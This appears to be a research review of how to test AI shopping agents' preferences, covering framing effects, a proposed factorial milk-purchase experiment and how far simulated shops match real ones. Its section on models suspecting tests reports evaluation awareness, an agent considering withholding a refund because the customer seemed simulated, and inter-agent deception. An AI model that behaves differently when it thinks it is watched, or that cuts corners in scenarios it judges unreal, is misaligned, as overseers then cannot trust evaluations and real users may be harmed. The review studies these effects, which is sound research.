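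For *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions of principle and several concrete scenarios for each. They reworded each general question ten times and recorded how often the model endorsed a principle and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. The average gap between these two rates was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle 90 per cent of the time and followed it 53 per cent of the time would have a gap of 0.37. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

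These gaps probably overstate the inconsistency. Chance produces some of the gap because the measure ignores the direction of each difference. With ten answers of each kind, a model that chose at random would have an average gap of about 0.18. Some scenarios also changed a relevant detail. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, and it steered a car into one person to save five, but not into two people. It may have been weighing the number of deaths against a reluctance to cause them rather than abandoning a principle.

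In one of Trhlik and colleagues' experiments on how the surrounding task affects choices, five models compared 15 countries on six traits. Changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37 per cent of 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B alone, changing the task also had a significant effect in 37 per cent of comparisons, while rewording the prompt did in 10 per cent and changing the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) did in 5 per cent. Chance alone would produce about 5 per cent at the usual significance level.

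In their other experiment, the models ranked 50 outcomes, such as averting a death, receiving money or saving animals. The overall rankings hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which models traded money for lives typically varied by a factor of 1.89. If shopping works the same way, an agent could prefer cheap milk in every setting and still pay very different amounts for an extra star.

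The researchers could not tell whether the models' preferences had changed or only their guesses about what the user expected. They found that the bare question, without a task, gave results as distinctive as any task did. The silent instruction "Buy milk" may therefore be one context among many, so an experimenter should test it in several settings, such as a family shopping list and an office order.

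*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) also reports evidence of more stable preferences. The researchers criticise Gu and colleagues' scenarios as hypothetical, and had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out, or at least begin, the one they chose. The models largely agreed about which types of question they preferred to answer, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings. All 20 tended to avoid requests for product recommendations. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. But unlike Trhlik and colleagues, the researchers did not vary the surrounding task, so both sets of results could be right.

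The portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster tested, mostly transitive but sensitive to order, show a similar split.

### People respond to framing too

If stable values required strict invariance, people would have none either. The human shoppers in the ABxLab experiment also responded to nudges. Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions and found that groupings based on only one or two dimensions matched the full grouping about as poorly as random groupings did. This was true of people's answers as well as models'.

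This is a good objection to requiring zero change, but an equivalence test allows an effect up to the margin. The experimenter can compare that effect with the agent's response to something relevant. If a discount label moves carton A's share by 4 points and a one-dollar price cut moves it by 30, it is reasonable to say the agent favours low cost. If the label moves it by 25, the claim is much weaker.

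*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's values as a probability distribution, with a hidden core whose expression varies with context. Researchers need to say in advance how much that expression may vary, because otherwise any set of choices would fit some hidden core.

There is also a practical reason to hold models to a stricter standard than people. Shoppers differ in what sways them, so their quirks partly cancel out across a market. A million agents running on one model share its quirks, so a seller who finds a label that sways the model can influence all of them.

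### When a heuristic is as broad as a value

Another objection is that, in behaviour, a value may be no more than a heuristic that generalises widely enough. An agent that always found the lowest total cost for milk, flights and printers would be following a rule, but it's hard to see what else a preference for low cost would require.

This seems right for predicting purchases. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which avoids the question of whether models feel anything. Betley and colleagues use "values" for preferences that reflect general principles, and don't assume that a model acts on them everywhere. On either definition, a value orientation differs from a heuristic mainly in how broadly it applies.

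The difference between following a rule and pursuing an outcome matters when they lead to different choices. An agent that picks the lowest price tag and an agent that keeps the total cost down will buy the same carton of milk until a delivery charge makes that carton more expensive overall. An experimenter therefore has to find pages where the visible feature is a poor guide to the outcome. Nobody can test every such page, so a claim about an agent's values should name the domains and formats in which it held. For example, an agent that passed tests with milk and flights could still choose a cheap printer that needs expensive ink.

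### The milk purchase as a factorial experiment

The original milk task could not separate these explanations, partly because the shop stored each ranking and reused it when an agent typed the same search. A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the factors, could do so. This version has three cartons of the same size, and "cheapest" always refers to the total cost:

| Factor | Levels | Number |
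|---|---|---|
| Position of the cheapest carton | Top, middle, bottom | 3 |
| Discount label | On the cheapest, on the dearest, on none | 3 |
| Famous brand name | On the cheapest, on the dearest, on none | 3 |
| Price format | One total, or a shelf price plus delivery | 2 |
| Price gap | Small or large ($0.50 or $2 for milk) | 2 |
| Rating of the cheapest carton | Equal to the others, or 0.3 stars lower | 2 |
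| Instruction | Silent, typical shopper, indifferent user | 3 |
| Domain | Milk, flights, printers | 3 |

The other two cartons go in the remaining positions at random. In the split format, the cheapest carton might cost $3.50 with free delivery, and the most expensive $3.00 plus $2.50 for delivery. Flights have a fare and a baggage fee, and printers have a purchase price and an ink cost, so the instructions must mention a suitcase for flights and a number of pages for printers.

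The silent instruction is "Buy milk". The second adds "I'm a typical shopper here, and most of us buy the most expensive one". The third instead adds "I'm indifferent between them, and a voucher covers any of them". *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) similarly tells the model that the user is indifferent on one attribute, such as vivid or muted finishes.

Multiplying the levels gives 1,944 combinations. Five runs of each, with a different set of products each time, would take 9,720 runs per model. These results would favour each explanation:

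| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Position rule | The same slot wins whatever is in it |
| Badge rule | Purchases follow the label, and the preference disappears on pages without one |
| Brand familiarity | Purchases follow the famous name, and the preference disappears when all the names are invented |
| Single-attribute heuristic | The agent buys the cheapest carton when it sees one total, and the dearest when the price is split |
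| Guess about the typical user | The agent buys the cheapest under the silent instruction, the dearest for the typical shopper, and shows no pattern by price for the indifferent user |
| Value orientation | The agent buys the cheapest in both formats and all three domains, even for the indifferent user, and accepts a lower rating more often when the saving is large |

The result will more likely be a mixture. For example, an agent might buy the cheapest carton in 80 per cent of runs when the instruction states no preference, and in 45 per cent when the user is indifferent. Chance would give 33 per cent, so most of the default would come from guessing what the user wants, but a smaller leaning towards low prices would remain. A conditional logit with a term for each factor could estimate the parts together.

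Across the whole experiment, each level of the label would appear in 3,240 runs, enough for a 5-point margin. For milk under the silent instruction, each level would appear in only 360 runs, enough for a margin of about 11 points. Running each combination that pairs milk with the silent instruction 24 times instead of five would reduce that margin to 5 points and add about 4,100 runs.

An agent that buys the carton with the highest total cost when the shelf price and delivery charge are listed separately may have ignored the delivery charge or added it incorrectly. The experimenter should ask the same model, in separate runs, which carton costs least in total. If it answers correctly but still buys the one with the lowest shelf price, poor arithmetic doesn't explain the choice.

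## How far simulated shops resemble real ones

An agent could pass every test in the factorial milk experiment and still shop differently on a real grocery site, where it would find hundreds of products and might have to work out the total price itself. Ecological validity is how well an experiment's results hold in the setting it represents.

### Control and realism

Experimenters gain control over a simulated shop by leaving out things that real shops contain. Gebreegziabher and colleagues used replicas partly to avoid CAPTCHAs, which block automated visitors. Their agents all saw the same listings, but never encountered a blocked page or a product that had sold out since the last visit.

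The table compares four set-ups. The examples are Gebreegziabher and colleagues' replicas, the ACES shop, ABxLab and Search Engine Journal's test with Shopify's catalogue.

| Set-up | Options | Detail pages | Search | Images | Real prices | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static replica sites | Varies by site | Mostly short summaries | Yes, with a language model ordering the results | Pages with coloured badges | Copied from real sites | No |
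| Programmable mock shop | 8 | None | Always returns the same eight products | Yes, except in the text version | Amazon prices, varied at random | No |
| Live pages edited in transit | 2 | Yes | None, as both pages are already open | None | The test shop's prices, sometimes edited | No |
| Saved catalogue results | 20 | None | One search, by the experimenter | Only if saved with the list | Yes, on the day of the search | No |

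ABxLab can edit live sites, but the trials in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* used OneStopMarket, a test shop from an existing benchmark, so they were less realistic than the method allows.

Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ShopGym*, built copies of three live shops using real product data and gave GPT-5 the same tasks on the live shops and the copies. GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7 per cent of runs on the live shops and 72.4 per cent on the copies, but the outcome differed between live shop and copy in 26.8 per cent of matched runs.

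Copying the shops may not have caused those differences. As in comparisons between models, chance alone produces some disagreement. If every task were equally hard, it would produce disagreement on about 40 per cent of tasks (2 × 0.725 × 0.275). Repeated runs on the live shops would measure the actual rate.

Some tasks were easier on the copies. GPT-5 successfully looked up the returns policy in 67 per cent of runs on the copies and 44 per cent on the live shops, which had longer policy pages. All the tasks had a standard for success, so the close match in success rates doesn't show that an agent would buy the same mousepad in both places when any mousepad would do.

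### Eight products instead of hundreds

When there are fewer options, a cue's effect looks larger in percentage points but smaller as a ratio. Suppose all the products on a page are equally attractive, and one receives a badge that multiplies its odds of being chosen by 2.89, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 and the Overall Pick badge.

| Products on the page | Share without the badge | Share with it | Gain | Ratio |
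|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 74.3% | 24.3 points | 1.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 29.2% | 16.7 points | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.8% | 1.8 points | 2.8 |

This calculation assumes that the agent considers every product, which is unlikely with a hundred of them. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about larger sets. It simulated a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

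Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating. The researchers scored a purchase as

utility = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the items. They added up the utilities to get consumer welfare.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw. An agent that looks capable with eight products may therefore make much worse choices on a full results page.

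The scoring rule makes the fall look steeper because it counts a restaurant without outdoor seating as worthless. At average prices, a right purchase adds P to welfare and a wrong one subtracts P. If every purchase had been right with three results, an error rate of 22 per cent would be enough to cut welfare by 44 per cent.

Agents in the marketplace also accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, a habit that a single page of products can't show. This gave fast businesses an advantage of 10 to 30 times over slower ones. List order made little difference to the choices of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the test used three identical businesses, and an agent can easily read three listings. In a list of 100, position could still determine which businesses an agent contacts.

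### Having to buy something

Allouah and colleagues instructed their agents to select one product. In ABxLab, a run ended once the agent had added a product to the cart or taken ten actions. Requiring a purchase overstates demand for unattractive products. It also hides any response to the general level of prices, because doubling every price lowers every product's score by the same amount and leaves the choice shares unchanged.

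The experimenter could add "buy nothing" as an option. In the earlier milk example, the scores of cartons A, B and C had exponentials of 3, 2 and 1. If the score for buying nothing has an exponential of 6, A's share falls from 50 to 25 per cent, though A still sells three times as often as C. Forcing a purchase therefore distorts the products' sales more than their ranking.

On real sites, buying nothing is often reasonable. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) checked four large merchants' published terms against specific shopping instructions and could not confirm that any offer met them. One resort's rate page didn't mention tax, so an agent could not tell whether the stay fit a fixed budget.

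### No chance to ask the user

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when agents can't consult the people they trade for. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded on their behalf. When the employees met to exchange the goods, one man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

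Asking the user a question would probably have prevented that purchase. A test that doesn't let agents ask questions therefore exaggerates how much their default preferences affect what users get, at least for agents that need approval before buying.

But people who would reject a second snowboard might well approve a purchase that costs a few dollars too much. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some employees in place of Claude Opus 4.5. As a buyer, Opus paid an estimated $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, and the median price was $12. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

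### Invented ratings and complete prices

An agent in a mock shop can't check a star rating against reviews elsewhere, as it could on the open web, so it has to believe the rating or ignore it. Mock shops therefore probably overstate the influence of ratings that an agent has reason to doubt. They will also overstate the influence of ratings if the invented ones vary more than real ones, because products will then differ in rating more often. They will understate it if a rating looks so implausible that the agent disregards it.

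False claims about a business sway some models more than others. When Bansal and colleagues added made-up awards or customer numbers to a business's description, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were largely unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent that business more payments.

Prices are often clearer in a mock shop than in a real one. In an automated assessment of 330 online merchants, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues could determine the full cost from the published pages of only 18. An agent might find the total at checkout, but if it compares products before then, it has to work with incomplete prices. A test that shows one complete price per product is therefore likely to overstate how well agents keep costs down on live sites.

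### Products the model remembers

A model may have learned about some of the Amazon products in ACES during training. If it learned that a lamp had good reviews, lowering the displayed rating may affect its choice less than it would for an unfamiliar lamp. The experiment would then understate the effect of the page's cues. Prior knowledge could instead strengthen the effect of price, since a displayed price of $27 may reduce the model's chance of choosing the lamp more if it learned that the lamp cost $20.

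*WebPageBench* (2026) removed the logos from its mock sites and gave the web addresses neutral names so that a model would not recognise a well-known platform. ShopGym can generate whole shops with invented brands and products. These steps help an experimenter measure cues, but they make the test less like real shopping, where agents find products they remember. The name swaps described earlier would show how much memory matters. The experimenter could also ask the model, in a separate run without the page, what each product usually costs.

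### When a model suspects a test

Newer models often recognise tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely differs between tests and real use. This awareness has so far had modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic was more worried about Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results of a test involving blackmail and other extreme acts because the model had so often recognised the scenarios as artificial.

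In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but obviously dangerous instructions could also have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. But in *Trilemma* (2026), which tested whether agents would deceive one another, agents in two of the roles suspected a test in 41 of 140 cases and deceived at a similar rate in those cases and the rest.

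Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model less careful. According to notes on a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a defective item in a simulated business because a simulated customer could not be harmed. A shopping agent might similarly decide that saving simulated money doesn't matter.

The bias in a shopping test could therefore be in either direction. An agent that suspects a test of gullibility might avoid a carton with a discount label that it would normally choose, while one that thinks the purchase isn't real might take the first acceptable carton. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares the problem to demand characteristics, the clues that people in psychology experiments use to guess what the researcher wants. In its tests, suspicion grew over a long conversation, which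 is another reason to start each purchase in a new one.

Counting how often agents mention being tested is useful but misses suspicions they don't write down. A better design would vary how artificial the page looks. The experimenter could test the discount label on a page with three cartons called "Brand 1", "Brand 2" and "Brand 3", and on one with ordinary names, delivery slots and a few irrelevant products. If the label has the same effect on both pages, suspicion is less likely to explain it. Realistic graphics may matter less than expected, since the models in *SayDo* rarely said their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images did not look like photographs.

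### Agents that spent real money

In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), agents used real money to buy data from simulated sellers. They paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Twelve models each attempted 80 tasks, some of which included dishonest sellers. When a seller asked for a second payment for data already bought, agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

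Some agents clearly weren't careful even with real money. But the experiment had no version with imaginary money, so it can't show whether real money made any difference. The amounts were also tiny. In one task, the whole budget was 2.4 cents and the repeat charge was a tenth of a cent. Each model attempted each task only once. The researchers' company also runs the service the agents worked through.

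Other trials have had agents sell goods. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* describes a real vending business in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold items at a loss and turned down $100 for drinks that cost $15. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven AI-run vending machines with more than $14,000 in sales. The company's co-founder argues that simulations miss the economic and social pressures of a real business, such as customers who keep asking for discounts.

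None of these trials gave an agent an open request such as "buy milk" and then changed one cue on the page to test its default preferences. *Project Deal* came closest to everyday shopping, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, but its agents already had some information about what their users wanted.

### The model and the product around it

A commercial shopping agent combines a language model with other components. The company usually adds a system prompt, which contains hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may also store facts about the user, such as their shoe size, and use separate software to narrow thousands of products down to a list the model can read.

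These additions change both the instruction and the page that the model receives. Even a general system prompt can change the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than when developers used the model without a system prompt. A shopping company could also use the system prompt to tell its agent to favour certain merchants, and a test of the model without that prompt would not reveal this.

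Ranking can have a larger effect on purchases than the model's own preferences, because the model can't choose an item that is missing from its list. If a model buys the cheapest carton in 90 per cent of runs when that carton is listed, but the ranking software lists it in only 40 per cent of runs, the full shopping system buys it 36 per cent of the time. A tester with access only to the full system would see a weak preference for low prices, while one testing the model alone would see a strong one.

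Agents also differ in which websites they can read. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried to read 555 merchants' home pages with two programs that identified themselves as automated. Both programs failed on 19 per cent of the sites, and on 29 per cent of the retail sites. An agent that works inside the user's own browser may be able to read some of these sites, so two agents built on the same model could choose from different products.

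### What should carry over

The existence and direction of an effect are the findings most likely to hold on a real site. If randomly adding a badge makes a model buy a product more often, the model responds to such badges and will probably do so on other pages. The evidence is stronger when the direction stays the same across formats and models, as it did for the Overall Pick badge in ACES.

The direction of a position effect is less dependable, since Claude Sonnet 4's preferred positions changed with the page format.

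The size of an effect should not transfer from a simulated shop to a real one, because it depends on the number and quality of the other products. Market shares should not transfer either, because they also depend on the ranking software, which shops admit the agent, which models people use and what users ask for. For example, the Fitbit Inspire's share of purchases in ACES does not predict its share of real sales. A null result may also fail to transfer if the test had too few products for the cue to matter.

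### From the mock shop to a live site

An experimenter can add realism in stages while keeping the model and cue the same. If the cue's effect disappears, the stage where it disappears suggests why.

| Stage | What changes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Mock shop | Only the discount label, among a few products in random order | Whether the label affects purchases, and in which direction |
| Larger mock shop | Hundreds of products, search, detail pages, and the options to ask or buy nothing | Whether the agent still finds the labelled product and responds to the label |
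| Copy of a real shop | Real layout and prices, with real and invented brand names | Whether familiar products or a more realistic page change the result |
| Live site, stopping before payment | Live stock and advertisements, with the label added in transit | Whether the direction holds on pages the experimenter doesn't control |
| Commercial agent, with a small budget | The company's instructions, memory and ranking, and a real payment | Whether the finished product behaves like the model |

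The copy need not be expensive, since Savadikar and colleagues generated shops for about $60 each. On the live site, editing the page in transit changes only what the agent sees. This may not be possible with a commercial agent that runs on its company's own computers. A cooperating merchant could instead show different versions of its shop to different visitors. *SimGym* (2026) already sends agents to two versions of a live shop, although its purpose is to predict how human customers would respond.

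Realistic tests also need more runs. Detecting the badge effect in the earlier table would take about 60 runs on each version of the page with two equally good products, but about 870 with 100 products, because the badge then raises the product's share of choices only from 1 to 2.8 per cent. Stopping before payment makes that many runs affordable. To check that the agent pays for what it put in the cart, the experimenter could then let it complete a few dozen purchases, cancelling the orders where the shop allows it.
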